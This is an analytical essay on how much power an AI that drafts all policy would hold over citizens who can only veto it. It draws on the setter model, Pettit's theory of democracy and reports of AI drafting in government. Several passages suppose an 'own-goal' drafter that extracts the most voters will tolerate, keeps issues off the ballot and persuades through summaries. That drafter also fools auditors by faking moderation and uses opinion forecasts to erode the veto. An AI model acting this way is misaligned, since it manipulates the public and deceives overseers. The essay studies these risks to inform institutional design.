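# Agenda-setting power of a policy-drafting AI when citizens hold only a veto

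## An AI that writes policy and citizens who can only reject it

Agenda-setting power is the influence that comes from deciding which options other people vote on. A committee chair has some, as does a school board that asks residents to approve a budget, because voters can vote only on the options they are given. Economists and political scientists have studied this power in legislatures, local referendums and laboratory experiments since the 1970s. Their work is relevant to an untried form of government in which an artificial intelligence system writes every policy and citizens can only accept or reject it.

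A drafter writes a proposal, and citizens vote yes or no on it. If a majority votes yes, the proposal becomes policy. Otherwise, a default policy fixed in advance by the rules applies, such as last year's budget carried forward. Only the drafter may put a proposal to the vote, and nobody else may amend it, so the drafter has a proposal monopoly and citizens have only a veto. "Drafter" here means the AI system together with the people who choose the model, write its instructions and decide what information it receives.

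### Why the idea appeals

Suppose that AI systems come to judge policy better than voters do. Giving them the final decision would end self-government and leave no protection if their judgement turned out to be bad or their aims wrong. Leaving everything to voters would waste the AI systems' better judgement. Having an AI draft policy and letting citizens veto it seems to avoid both problems. Writing a transport plan takes knowledge of traffic, engineering and public finance, but citizens need much less knowledge to notice that a plan would make their own lives worse.

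The division of labour is an old one. James Harrington, an English republican of the seventeenth century, wanted a small senate to propose laws and a popular assembly to accept or reject them. The political philosopher Philip Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, counts Harrington's scheme among the ancestors of his own theory of democracy. (Harrington's citizens did elect their senators, which is more than the citizens in the AI version get to do.)

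Another argument for a single drafter is consistency. Pettit illustrates the problem with three voters and three linked propositions. For a city, these might be that it should build a tram, that building it would require higher fares, and that fares should go up. The first voter wants the tram but denies that it requires higher fares, and opposes an increase. The second accepts the link but wants neither the tram nor the increase. The third says yes to all three. Each voter is consistent, yet majorities approve the tram, accept that it requires higher fares, and reject higher fares. A single drafter can at least write a plan whose parts fit together, though if it put the tram and the fares to separate votes, citizens could still accept one and reject the other. Pettit draws a different lesson, that the people should govern mainly through elected representatives and hold referendums only occasionally.

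### Authors and editors

Pettit argues that democracy needs two kinds of popular control. The people exercise authorial control when they shape what government proposes, chiefly by electing representatives who offer competing programmes. They exercise editorial control when they contest what government has proposed or done, through courts, tribunals, ombudsmen, a parliamentary opposition or public protest.

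Pettit calls for the people to have both authorial and editorial control over policy. Authorial control guards against what he calls false negatives, policies that people's shared reasons would support but that never come up. The people also need editorial control to guard against false positives, which are policies that get through even though they serve only a faction.

A veto only helps citizens block bad policies that the AI proposes, not adopt good ones that it leaves out. For example, if the AI never puts the best transport plan for a city on the ballot, citizens can't get it there by voting against other plans.

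A veto is also a rather limited form of editing. Pettit's model is a newspaper editor, who can reject an article but can also amend it, negotiate with its author or issue guidelines beforehand. His contesting citizens act singly or in groups and argue their case before an impartial body, so a minority can win. They also need government to put its reasons on record to have a basis for their arguments. A yes-or-no referendum provides none of this by itself, and a minority that loses the vote has no recourse.

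The comparison with editors supports the veto in one respect. Pettit notes that editors have control even over articles they leave alone, because they could have stepped in and authors write with that in mind. Citizens with a veto have some of the same influence over policies they don't reject. It is harder to say whether this is enough to keep them from domination, Pettit's term for living under a power of interference that one does not control.

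### Three drafters and one budget

How much citizens lose by not being able to write proposals depends partly on the drafter's aims. Suppose a city sets one figure a year, its transport budget, and five citizens represent the electorate. Each citizen's ideal point is the budget they would pick if choosing alone, and these are 90, 110, 120, 140 and 170 million euros. The median citizen therefore wants 120 million. If the citizens reject a proposal, the city keeps last year's budget of 100 million, so each votes for whichever of the two sums is closer to their ideal point. If the median citizen prefers a larger budget to the default, so do the two who want to spend more, and three votes are enough to pass it.

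A public-interest drafter proposes what it judges best for citizens. Say that it forecasts steep costs from neglected bridges and proposes 130 million. The budget passes by three votes to two. (Had it judged 160 million best, it would have lost by the same margin, and it would have had to choose between defeat and a smaller figure.)

An own-goal drafter pursues its own aim and treats approval as a constraint. The aim may be well-intentioned. For example, the system might have been configured by a transport department that sincerely believes more transport spending is always better. Such a drafter looks for the largest sum that three of the five will accept. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's setter model, a formal account of a monopoly proposer facing voters, gives the method for finding it.

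An approval-maximising drafter aims only for the highest possible yes vote. It might propose 110 million, which four of the five citizens prefer to the default. No sum can win more votes, because the citizen at 90 million will reject an increase and the other four will reject a cut. The bridges affect its proposal only to the extent that voters already care about them.

In this city, the most popular proposal differs from the one the public-interest drafter thinks best. The vote count is also a poor guide to which drafter the citizens have, because a three-to-two win is equally consistent with the honest forecast about bridges and with a drafter pursuing what the department wants.

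### Proposing, withholding and persuading

The power to propose often comes with the power to keep an issue off the agenda. If the drafter never proposes a change to the night bus timetable, the existing timetable continues and citizens get no vote on it, because they can only reject proposals. A city charter could remove this power for some matters, for instance by requiring a budget proposal every year. A rule that made the drafter raise every question citizens care about would be much harder to write.

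The other is the power to persuade, which changes voters' preferences rather than the options they vote on. A drafter that also writes the ballot summary or answers questions about the plan can change what people believe about the bridges, and so how they rank 130 million against 100 million. The example above assumed that the five ideal points were fixed, but a persuasive drafter could move them.

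Distinguishing these powers matters because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. For example, allowing rival drafters' proposals on the ballot would not correct a misleading summary.

### How far AI drafting had gone by late 2026

The full arrangement remains hypothetical. Where governments draft law with AI, officials or legislators still choose the subject, amend the text and decide whether to adopt it, and citizens seldom vote on the result. But AI systems now do more of the drafting than would have seemed normal a few years ago.

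ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation intended to write federal regulations with a version of Gemini, Google's language model. The report drew on agency records and interviews with six staff members. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could handle 80 to 90 percent of the work. Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the regulation's actual text. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said at a later meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said. The department had by then used AI to draft one aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

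Other agencies use AI at an earlier or later stage. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to Ascher (2026) in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. Such a tool affects the agenda as well as the wording, because officials may never consider rescinding a regulation that it doesn't flag. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to analyse public comments, according to a news report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

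In Congress, AI-written drafts from members' staff and outside groups go to the House Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose nonpartisan lawyers prepare bills. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, cites Politico's finding that the office now spends longer repairing such drafts than it would writing the bills from scratch. The office already had a heavy workload, having prepared 30,494 bills in the last full Congress, nearly three times the number that members introduced. It had 78 attorneys in the first session of the current Congress.

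The repairs matter because choices of wording are also choices of policy. Wade Ballou, who led the office until 2024, gave the example of whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant, each of which would benefit somewhat different people. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) describes how Congress once settled such points. Members outlined the policy, and the chief tax drafter questioned their staff closely about alternatives and consequences before anyone wrote the statute. An office that asks a chatbot for a finished bill mostly skips that conversation, so the chatbot makes some of the choices by default, whether or not it has any aim of its own.

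Some tools also link drafting to a bill's chances of passing. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) describes a tool that helped House Republicans prepare $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts. The tool generates text to satisfy the Senate's Byrd Rule, which requires each provision to have a budgetary effect if the bill is to pass by simple majority instead of 60 votes. The company FiscalNote sells a platform that helps draft bills and forecasts whether bills will pass. The ability to draft bills and forecast their approval is most of what an AI drafter pursuing its own goal would need, although human lawmakers supply the goal for these tools.

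Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* that governments outside the United States have mostly used AI for supporting tasks. Britain's Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about water reform into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. Italy's Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and its Chamber of Deputies has backed a project that checks bills against drafting standards. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies is giving staff an internal chatbot. New Zealand's drafting office has tested AI on first drafts of the explanatory notes that accompany bills, which is closer to the power to persuade than the power to propose. Estonia's prime minister has encouraged parliament to check bills with AI, after a member of the public used an AI-built tool to find errors in a gambling tax law that were costing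 the state about €2 million a month.

Human review separates these cases from one in which the AI has a monopoly on drafting, and in places that review looks weak. One Transportation employee understood the presenter to envision staff who would "proofread this machine product." That department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. Will (2026) reported in October, in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture described keeping a human in the loop as "untenable" after staff cuts. Ascher argues that agencies should generate no more AI text than their staff can properly evaluate, and warns that even staff with enough time may come to rubber-stamp fluent, confident drafts. An official who only approves or returns such drafts holds something close to a veto, but still has the right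 to amend them.

The advocacy group Public Citizen opposes any use of AI in rulemaking by federal agencies. It expects them to continue anyway, so *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) sets out the group's recommendations for reducing the harm. In California, Assembly member Maggy Krell planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). Lawmakers could still use AI for research and analysis, but a law would be void if AI had replaced human judgement in making it. Krell did not explain how anyone would establish this, which may be hard because staff and lobbyists already write many bills that legislators adopt with few changes.

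Krell chose an amendment over an ordinary bill because an amendment must go to the voters. Two-thirds of each house would have to approve the text, and Californians would then vote yes or no on wording they could not change.

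## How a sole proposer moves the outcome despite a veto

Voters who can only say yes or no still limit what a drafter can get away with, and the setter model gives a way to work out how much. Its inventors meant it as a correction to the economics of their day. Economists commonly assumed that public spending would settle at the level the median citizen wanted, because two candidates competing for a majority would both end up promising it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, pointed out that in many American localities a board or bureau has a proposal monopoly over the budget, so the median citizen can't hold out for a better figure. (At the time, 22 states required referendums on local school taxes and budgets.)

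### The model step by step

Policy is a point on a line, such as a budget or a tax rate. Each citizen has an ideal point and single-peaked preferences, meaning they like a policy less the further it lies from that point in either direction. The simplest version of the model also makes preferences symmetric, so overshooting by 10 is as bad as undershooting by 10. *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) applies this version to a legislature facing a president. Here, the median citizen's ideal point is m and the drafter's is s. The law fixes a default, q, which the drafter cannot change.

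The drafter proposes one policy, x. Citizens vote once between x and q, and a simple majority decides. Everyone knows where q and x lie, and the drafter also knows what citizens want. Indifferent citizens vote for x.

We can find the outcome by working backwards from the vote. The median citizen votes yes if the proposal x is at least as close to m as the default q is, that is, if |x − m| ≤ |q − m|. The proposals that pass this test form the acceptance set, which runs from q to 2m − q when the default is below m, and from 2m − q to q when it is above m. The point 2m − q is as far from m as q is, on the opposite side.

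As with the city's transport budget, the median citizen's vote decides the result, because everyone on one side of the median citizen votes the same way they do, and together they are a majority.

The drafter therefore looks for the point in the acceptance set that is closest to s. If s itself is in the set, the drafter proposes s and gets everything it wants. If s lies outside, the best it can do is the nearest edge. For a drafter that wants more than the median citizen, facing a default that is lower than the median citizen would like (q < m < s), the best offer is

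x* = min(s, 2m − q).

More generally, the outcome is never on the opposite side of m from the drafter, and its distance from m is

|x* − m| = min(|s − m|, |q − m|).

In words, policy ends up as far from the median citizen as the drafter is or as the default is, whichever distance is smaller.

### A drafter at 90 and a median citizen at 50

Suppose policies lie on a scale from 0 to 100, where the median citizen's ideal is m = 50 and the drafter's is s = 90. If the default is 20, the median citizen will accept anything from 20 to 80, so the drafter proposes 80. This moves the policy 60 points but leaves the median citizen no better off, since 80 is as far from 50 as 20 is. If the default is 40, the drafter can get only 60, and if it is 50, the drafter can't move the policy. But if the default is 0, the median citizen will accept anything up to 100, so the drafter gets 90, just as it would if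 citizens had no veto.

| Default (q) | Acceptance set | Outcome if s = 90 | Outcome if s = 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 100 | 90 | 55 |
| 20 | 20 to 80 | 80 | 55 |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 60 | 55 |
| 50 | 50 only | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 55 |
| 95 | 5 to 95 | 90 | 55 |

When the default is 70, a drafter whose ideal point is 90 leaves policy where it is. A majority would like a cut, but only the drafter can propose one, and it prefers not to. *Pivotal Politics*, a set of university lecture slides on presidents and legislatures, finds the same pattern in similar cases. A default between the two ideal points stays in place, while an extreme default leaves the proposer unconstrained.

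In Romer and Rosenthal's original version, the drafter has no ideal point and wants to spend as much as possible. They had in mind someone like a school superintendent, whose motives may be as sincere as those of the transport department in the earlier example. Such a drafter always proposes the highest amount in the acceptance set, so with a default of 0 the outcome would be 100 instead of 90.

In their version, most voters may do better if the drafter can levy some tax without asking them, a result they call "seemingly perverse". Suppose the law in the example lets the drafter impose 40 on its own authority and requires a vote only for other amounts. Because the default is then 40 instead of 20, the outcome falls from 80 to 60. This is closer to what the median citizen wants, even though citizens have lost part of their veto.

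How far the drafter can move the outcome depends on whether the median citizen minds overspending and underspending equally. With a default of 20, the drafter can reach only 65 if the citizen minds overspending twice as much as underspending. If the citizen instead minds underspending twice as much, the drafter can get the full 90 it wants. The drafter therefore has most to gain on subjects where people fear having too little, which may well include hospitals and flood defences.

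### Three drafters in the same example

The last column of the table shows a drafter at 55, only 5 points from the median citizen, m. It would choose 55 even if it could decide alone, so it does little harm under any default and the veto hardly matters. The veto restrains a drafter most when the drafter's aims are far from the citizens' and the default is close to what the citizens want.

Suppose there are 101 citizens, one at each whole number from 0 to 100, and the default is 20. A drafter whose own goal is 90 proposes 80 and wins with 51 votes. A public-interest drafter might judge 65 best, perhaps because it knows about costs that citizens have overlooked, and its proposal gets 58 votes.

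A drafter that maximises approval proposes 21. Everyone whose ideal point is above 20 prefers 21 to the default, which gives it 80 votes, and each further step towards the middle loses supporters at the lower end. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) studies communities that search for such a proposal, the one that the most members prefer to the status quo. The vote count measures how many people prefer the proposal, but not by how much, so the median citizen gets 21 despite wanting 50.

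If the default is raised to 40, the public-interest drafter's 65 would get only 48 votes, so it has to settle for 60. The own-goal drafter also proposes 60. The veto restrains a drafter that knows something useful as much as one pursuing its own ends.

### The old bridge

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate their model with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. A special tax would pay for the new bridge, and building it means demolishing the old one. If voters say no, they keep the old bridge. The default is therefore a bridge of a certain quality rather than a level of spending.

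The condition of the old bridge strongly affects how large a replacement the department can get past the voters. Voters who would turn down an extravagant replacement for a sound bridge may accept one if their bridge is falling down. By ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, though, once a replacement is worthwhile, the old bridge's condition has no bearing on how large the new one should be.

Romer and Rosenthal show this with curves for three voters, but it can also be shown with numbers. Suppose the voters would ideally spend $10 million, $20 million and $30 million on a new bridge. The old bridge is in fair condition, so each voter would rather keep it than accept a sum more than $8 million above or below their ideal. A department that wants to spend as much as possible proposes $28 million, the most that two voters will accept, and wins the votes of the $20 million and $30 million voters.

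Let the old bridge decay until each voter would put up with a sum 25 million from their ideal. The department can now get 45 million. All three voters would rather spend 30 million, including the one who wants the most expensive bridge, but none of them can propose it. (If the old bridge were so good that voters would tolerate a difference of only 4 million, no replacement would pass.)

With these numbers, the department always needs the middle voter's support, because all three voters' dissatisfaction grows at the same rate. Romer and Rosenthal's curves have different shapes, so the decisive voter, the one whose limit sets the proposal, changes several times as the old bridge improves. When the bridge is very bad, it is the middle voter. When the bridge is somewhat better, it is the voter who would ideally spend the least, then the one who would ideally spend the most, and so on. A drafter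 therefore needs to know how strongly different citizens dislike the default, as well as the median citizen's ideal point.

The bridge example also illustrates the paper's argument for a sole proposer. If the bridge is in fair condition and anyone may propose any sum, a majority prefers 20 million to 28 million. But a majority also prefers the old bridge to 20 million, because that sum is 10 million away from what two of the voters want. And 28 million defeats the old bridge, as before. Whichever option is ahead, another can defeat it. With one proposer and one vote, 28 million passes and the process ends.

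Romer and Rosenthal write that "the controlled agenda always creates a decision". They compare it in this respect to dictatorship, which also takes little time and effort to reach a decision. This is an advantage if a city needs a budget by a certain date, but it doesn't show that the decision is good. Two of the three voters would have preferred 20 million to the sum that passed.

### What the veto guarantees

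The decisive voter ends up no worse off than under the default, because that voter can always reject the proposal. With the drafter at 90, the veto brings policy down from 90 to 80 if the default is 20, and to 60 if the default is 40.

But a guarantee of being no worse off than under the default gives citizens little protection when the default is ruinous, because the drafter can keep all the gains from escaping it. In the example with a default of 20, the median citizen is equally badly off before and after the vote.

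The guarantee also doesn't cover everybody. The 50 citizens with ideal points below 50 are worse off at 80 than they were at 20, and a citizen whose ideal point is 20 has gone from a perfect policy to one 60 points away. A majority may also prefer some other policy to the one it approves. Of the 101 citizens, 65 would choose 50 over 80, but they never get to vote on that choice.

### When the assumptions fail

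Rosenthal (1990) reviewed the model twelve years later in *The Setter Model* and wrote that it puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". Some of its assumptions favour the drafter and others favour the citizens, so relaxing them can move the result either way.

A real drafter may lack full information about what voters will accept. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) extended the model to uncertain turnout. Cameron and McCarty analyse a proposer unsure which of two types it faces, and their method also applies to the running example. Suppose the default is 20, the drafter's ideal point is 90, and the median citizen is at either 50 or 35. A median citizen at 35 would accept at most 50. The drafter can safely propose 50, which passes either way, or risk proposing 80, which fails if the median citizen is at 35.

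The safe proposal, 50, leaves the drafter 40 points from its ideal. If p is the probability that the median citizen is at 35, the bolder proposal leaves the drafter 10 points away with probability 1 − p and 70 points away with probability p, or 10 + 60p on average. The bolder proposal is better for the drafter when p is below one half, though citizens veto it if the median is at 35. When p is above one half, the drafter proposes 50. A median citizen whose ideal point is 50 then gets exactly what they want, but only because the drafter wanted to avoid a veto from a median citizen at 35. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) finds the same choice between a safe and a bold offer when the drafter faces a whole electorate.

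Citizens therefore gain from being hard to predict. In this example, better forecasts of their votes help the drafter but never the median citizen, which counts against giving an AI drafter detailed data on what each district would tolerate. The same data would help a public-interest drafter serve citizens, so the drafter's aims also matter. Uncertainty may even lead a proposer to give up most of its power. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that a proposer can do best by offering a menu of every policy between the default and its own ideal point, from which a single veto-holder often picks their own favourite policy.

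Voters' ignorance has the opposite effect. *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information* (Lupia 1992) models voters who know the default but not exactly what the proposal contains or what the drafter wants. Without other information, they would not notice if the drafter moderated its proposal, so it proposes its favourite policy. With a default of 20, informed citizens would reject a proposal of 90, but citizens who believe it is about 60 would pass it. The median citizen would then be 40 points from their ideal instead of 30, so the veto no longer guarantees them an outcome at least as good as the default. Lupia finds that easily obtained cues, such as an endorsement from a reliable group, can bring voters closer to the choice they would make if fully informed.

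When a policy varies along a single dimension, the drafter always needs the median citizen's support, but most policies have several parts. Cameron and McCarty note that extra dimensions would change little in the simpler models if a single actor, such as a president, holds the veto. When an electorate holds it, the drafter can choose which majority to please. Suppose three equally large districts each receive 30 million from a fund of 90 million. The drafter could offer 31 million to two of them and nothing to the third, and keep 28 million for a project of its own. The proposal passes because two districts gain slightly. The drafter could have left out any of the three, so none of them can count on the veto for protection.

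*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) analyses a drafter that can make several proposals in a row, with each one that passes becoming the new default. If policy varies along only one dimension, the drafter can't improve on any policy that already lies between its own ideal point and the median citizen's. With three or more dimensions, unless the policy is already the drafter's favourite, there is almost always a change that both the drafter and a majority prefer. Given enough rounds, the drafter gets its favourite policy or something very close to it, even if voters foresee the whole sequence. The one-dimensional model may therefore understate the power of an AI that drafts entire programmes.

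**Sincere voting.** The model assumes that citizens vote for whichever option they prefer, which is a mild assumption for a single final vote between two options. A citizen's vote matters only if it is decisive, and a decisive vote against their own preference can only leave them worse off. Citizens might still reject a proposal because they resent how little it offers them. Cameron and McCarty point to experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People sometimes refuse stingy offers that would leave them better off. If the median citizen insisted on a proposal at least 10 points closer to their ideal than the default, a drafter facing a default of 20 could get 70 at most, not 80. Voters known to be stubborn would do better than the model implies, but only if they were willing to accept the default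 when the drafter misjudged them.

Cameron and McCarty report a result by the political scientist David Primo that a single veto-holder gains nothing by rejecting the first draft and waiting for a better one. The result applies when the veto-holder faces the same proposer repeatedly and each knows what the other wants. In the last round, the proposer makes the same offer it would make if there were only one vote. The veto-holder therefore gains nothing by waiting for that round, so the same offer passes in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Primo finds the same outcome even when there is no last round.

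A veto-holder can gain by waiting if the proposer is unsure what it will accept, because a rejection may suggest that the veto-holder is hard to satisfy. In *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2022) find that when both sides are patient, the veto-holder's private information can remove most of the proposer's advantage. But waiting is not a reliable remedy, because under some conditions there is also another stable pattern of play in which the proposer does as well as if it could commit to its future offers in advance.

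## Why a record without vetoes proves little

In the setter model with full information, citizens never reject a proposal, because the drafter only proposes what they will accept. An AI drafter could therefore win every referendum for ten years. That record would not show that citizens like its policies, as its supporters might claim, or that the unused veto is worthless, as its critics might.

### Influence without a trace

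Carl Friedrich argued in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937) that most influence works "without any outward appearance of change". People who expect an objection adjust their plans before anyone objects, so an observer sees only agreement.

Someone once asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had forced the office to change course. Friedrich thought this answer missed most of the public's influence. Officials discussed almost daily how Parliament and the public would react to a move, and they avoided other reversals by judging those reactions correctly.

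Friedrich did not assume that such influence was good. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, held back from announcing that Britain would fight alongside France and Russia because he believed the announcement would force the cabinet to resign. Some people, including the French statesman Raymond Poincaré, counted this hesitation among the major causes of the war.

The rule of anticipated reactions, as Friedrich states it, starts from a reversal. If a group has forced at least one, its influence probably extends to many decisions that it never contested. The Venezuela dispute is therefore evidence that the public mattered the rest of the time too. (In a later book, *Man and His Government*, Friedrich gave the rule a chapter of its own.)

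This makes citizens' influence hard to measure where no reversal has happened. People who believe that citizens control the drafter can credit them with concessions nobody saw, while skeptics can point to the lack of evidence. An AI drafter that forecast every reaction correctly would never provide even one case like Venezuela.

Cameron and McCarty reach a similar conclusion from the formal model. If everyone knows what everyone else wants, no vetoes occur, yet the veto can still move policy. The number of vetoes is therefore no measure of the veto's power. For example, against the drafter at 90, the veto moves policy by 30 points if the default is 40 and not at all if it is 0. Citizens approve every proposal in both cases.

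If the default is 20, citizens would approve both a proposal of 80 from a drafter pursuing its own goal and a proposal of 50 from a public-interest drafter that judges 50 best, so neither drafter would have a veto on its record.

Comparing places or periods with and without a working veto would show more about how much a veto changes policy than counting vetoes would. Cameron and McCarty suggest such a comparison for American presidents, who by some accounts used the veto in the early decades only to protect the Constitution. If so, Congress should have passed more laws against presidents' wishes then than it did later. A city can't make this comparison if it has had only one drafter and one set of rules.

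### What happens when the default moves

A city could instead watch how the drafter responds when the default changes for a reason unrelated to what citizens need. Suppose a court corrects how the city calculates last year's budget, which raises the default from 20 to 30. The own-goal drafter has to cut its offer from 80 to 70, because the median citizen now has a better alternative. The public-interest drafter still offers 50.

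| Default | Own-goal drafter (ideal point 90) | Public-interest drafter (judges 50 best) | Public-interest drafter (judges 65 best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 50 | 65 |
| 10 | 90 | 50 | 65 |
| 20 | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| 30 | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| 45 | 55 | 50 | 55 |

The test can miss a drafter that is exploiting citizens. When the default rises from 0 to 10, the own-goal drafter doesn't change its proposal either, because citizens would accept its favourite policy at both defaults. The test can also wrongly flag a drafter that is serving citizens. Once the default passes 35, citizens will no longer accept 65, so a public-interest drafter that judges 65 best has to lower its proposal along with the own-goal drafter.

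Researchers who study presidential vetoes have the same difficulty. Cameron and McCarty note that the model's predictions depend on where the default lies relative to both sides' ideal points, none of which is easy to measure. Events that move the default also tend to change what people need. For example, a recession that shrinks this year's budget, which sets next year's default, may also leave more people dependent on buses.

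Still, the approach has worked at least once. According to Cameron and McCarty, Kiewiet and McCubbins studied federal spending bills, taking into account the funding level that would normally apply if no bill passed. They found that the veto gives presidents strong power to cut budgets but much less power to raise them.

Auditors of an AI drafter wouldn't need to wait for a court ruling, because they could give copies of the system the same brief with different defaults and compare the proposals. A drafter pursuing its own goal that expected this test could offer 70 whether the default was 20 or 30. It would give up 10 points when the default was 20 to look like a public-interest drafter, and citizens would benefit from that concession.

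### Narrow and wide victories

Vote margins provide another clue. In the example with 101 citizens and a default of 20, the own-goal drafter's proposal of 80 passes with 51 votes, while a proposal of 50 passes with 66. A drafter that keeps winning by a vote or two is probably asking for as much as citizens will tolerate.

But a public-interest drafter that judges 65 best also wins with just 51 votes if the default is 40, because it has to settle for 60. A worse default also makes an exploitative proposal more popular. With a default of 0, the drafter pursuing its own goal offers 90 and gets 56 votes. The approval-maximising drafter wins by the widest margin, with 80 votes for a proposal of 21, which leaves the median citizen 29 points from their ideal.

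An own-goal drafter may also win comfortably because it isn't sure what citizens will accept and leaves itself some room for error.

### How the drafter's uncertainty protects citizens

With a default of 20, the drafter, whose ideal is 90, makes the safe offer of 50 if it thinks the median citizen is more likely to be at 35 than at 50. If the probability of 35 is 0.6, that offer leaves the drafter 40 points from its ideal, compared with an average of 46 if it risked offering 80.

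A drafter that can tell where the median citizen stands offers 80 when the median is at 50, and 50 when the median is at 35. Its average distance from its ideal falls from 40 to 28, while the median citizen's rises from 9 to 21. Citizens approve every proposal in both situations, so the voting record would not show that they had lost their protection.

The drafter gains by acting on any forecast that locates the median correctly more than 60 percent of the time. If the forecast is right 80 percent of the time, the drafter offers 80 whenever the forecast points to a median of 50, and citizens reject 12 percent of all proposals. Above the 60 percent threshold, rejections become rarer as forecasts improve. A drafter may therefore have a record without vetoes because its forecasts are too poor to justify risky proposals, or because they are so accurate that its proposals carry no risk.

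A veto is better evidence than the absence of one. In this example, a drafter that wanted 50 would never be vetoed, because both possible medians accept 50. Cameron and McCarty find that vetoes become more likely as the expected gap between the proposer and the veto-holder widens. But a veto doesn't show which of them is right, and some proposers provoke one on purpose. In one model Cameron and McCarty review, a legislature does this to make the president look extreme.

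### How well language models predict opinions and votes

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how many randomly chosen people it would take to match a model's accuracy. They gave 16 models a description of a population and a survey question, and asked what share of people would choose each answer. On 961 older questions, the best model was as accurate as a poll of 23 people. On 250 questions that pollsters asked in October and November 2026, after training had ended for all the models, the best was as accurate as a poll of 49. For a question that divides people 60 to 40, that means typical errors of about 10 and 7 percentage points, compared with about 1.5 points for a random sample of 1,000 people.

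The averages conceal some large misses. A tenth of the older questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. Using more models hardly helped because they tend to make the same mistakes, and all 16 together were as informative as 25 respondents.

Models also tend to understate disagreement. In a preregistered test with 22 questions, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) found that a model ranked average answers fairly well (correlation 0.71). But its simulated answers varied too little, and their distribution differed detectably from the real one on 20 questions. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), written for the Pew Research Center, reports that simulated samples make some opinions look nearly universal. A drafter that relied on such samples could badly misjudge the point at which it would lose its majority.

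Individuals are harder to predict. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes models of 1,784 people, built from long records of their earlier answers and tested on 164 new questions. GPT-4.1, now an old model, scored 0.748 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the full record and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, trained similarly old models on Brazilians' choices between policy proposals. When both proposals came from the same presidential candidate's programme, the models predicted 65 to 77 percent of new choices correctly.

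A drafter can tolerate errors in predicting individual voters if those errors cancel out across the electorate. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) makes this argument about simulated Czech voters. The individual predictions were noisy, but the combined vote shares came about as close to the election result as late polls did.

The nearest thing to a test on referendums is *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026), in which leading models read the official summaries of 48 Swiss federal votes from 2021 to 2026 and voted yes or no. GPT-5.4 sided with the winners 47 times, including in 12 of the 13 closest votes, while Grok 4.20, the weakest model, did so 60 percent of the time. The models were casting their own votes rather than forecasting results, and GPT-5.4 may have remembered some results from its training data. A drafter would also need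 to know how far it could push a proposal before voters rejected it, which is harder than picking the winner.

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, simulated voters did worse than real ones. Across 14 Senate races, Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 for polling averages. (Verasight sells surveys, so it has an interest in the answer.)

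### How much protection remains

These error rates limit how far the drafter can move policy. In the example with 101 citizens and a default of 20, the drafter must move its proposal 2 points closer to the default for each extra percentage point of support. If it wants to lose no more than one referendum in 20, and its forecasting errors follow a bell curve, it can offer about 47 with a typical error of 10 percentage points, 57 with an error of 7, and 70 with an error of 3. With a perfect forecast, it could offer 80.

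A language model working alone would therefore leave citizens with much of their protection, but a drafter with recent survey results could remove most of it. Bang and colleagues found that an earlier result for the same question, typically 12 days old, was as accurate as a survey of 286 respondents, with an error of about 3 points. Seeing a question's overall result also improved the best model's estimates for groups such as young people or party supporters, from the equivalent of 27 respondents to 163. Such estimates would especially help a drafter that can choose which majority to please.

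Regular referendums would add to this data. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a model on answers to past experiments from a collection of 2.9 million responses. After training, its predictions for entirely new studies matched people's answers 36 percent better. A drafter could similarly train on past referendum results.

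Governments can already commission polls, and a good poll on a single plan beats any of these models. But no city could poll its residents on a thousand versions of a transport budget. A drafter could use a model to narrow the versions to a handful and then poll on those. Citizens who might hear about the poll would have no way of noticing the simulations that came before it.

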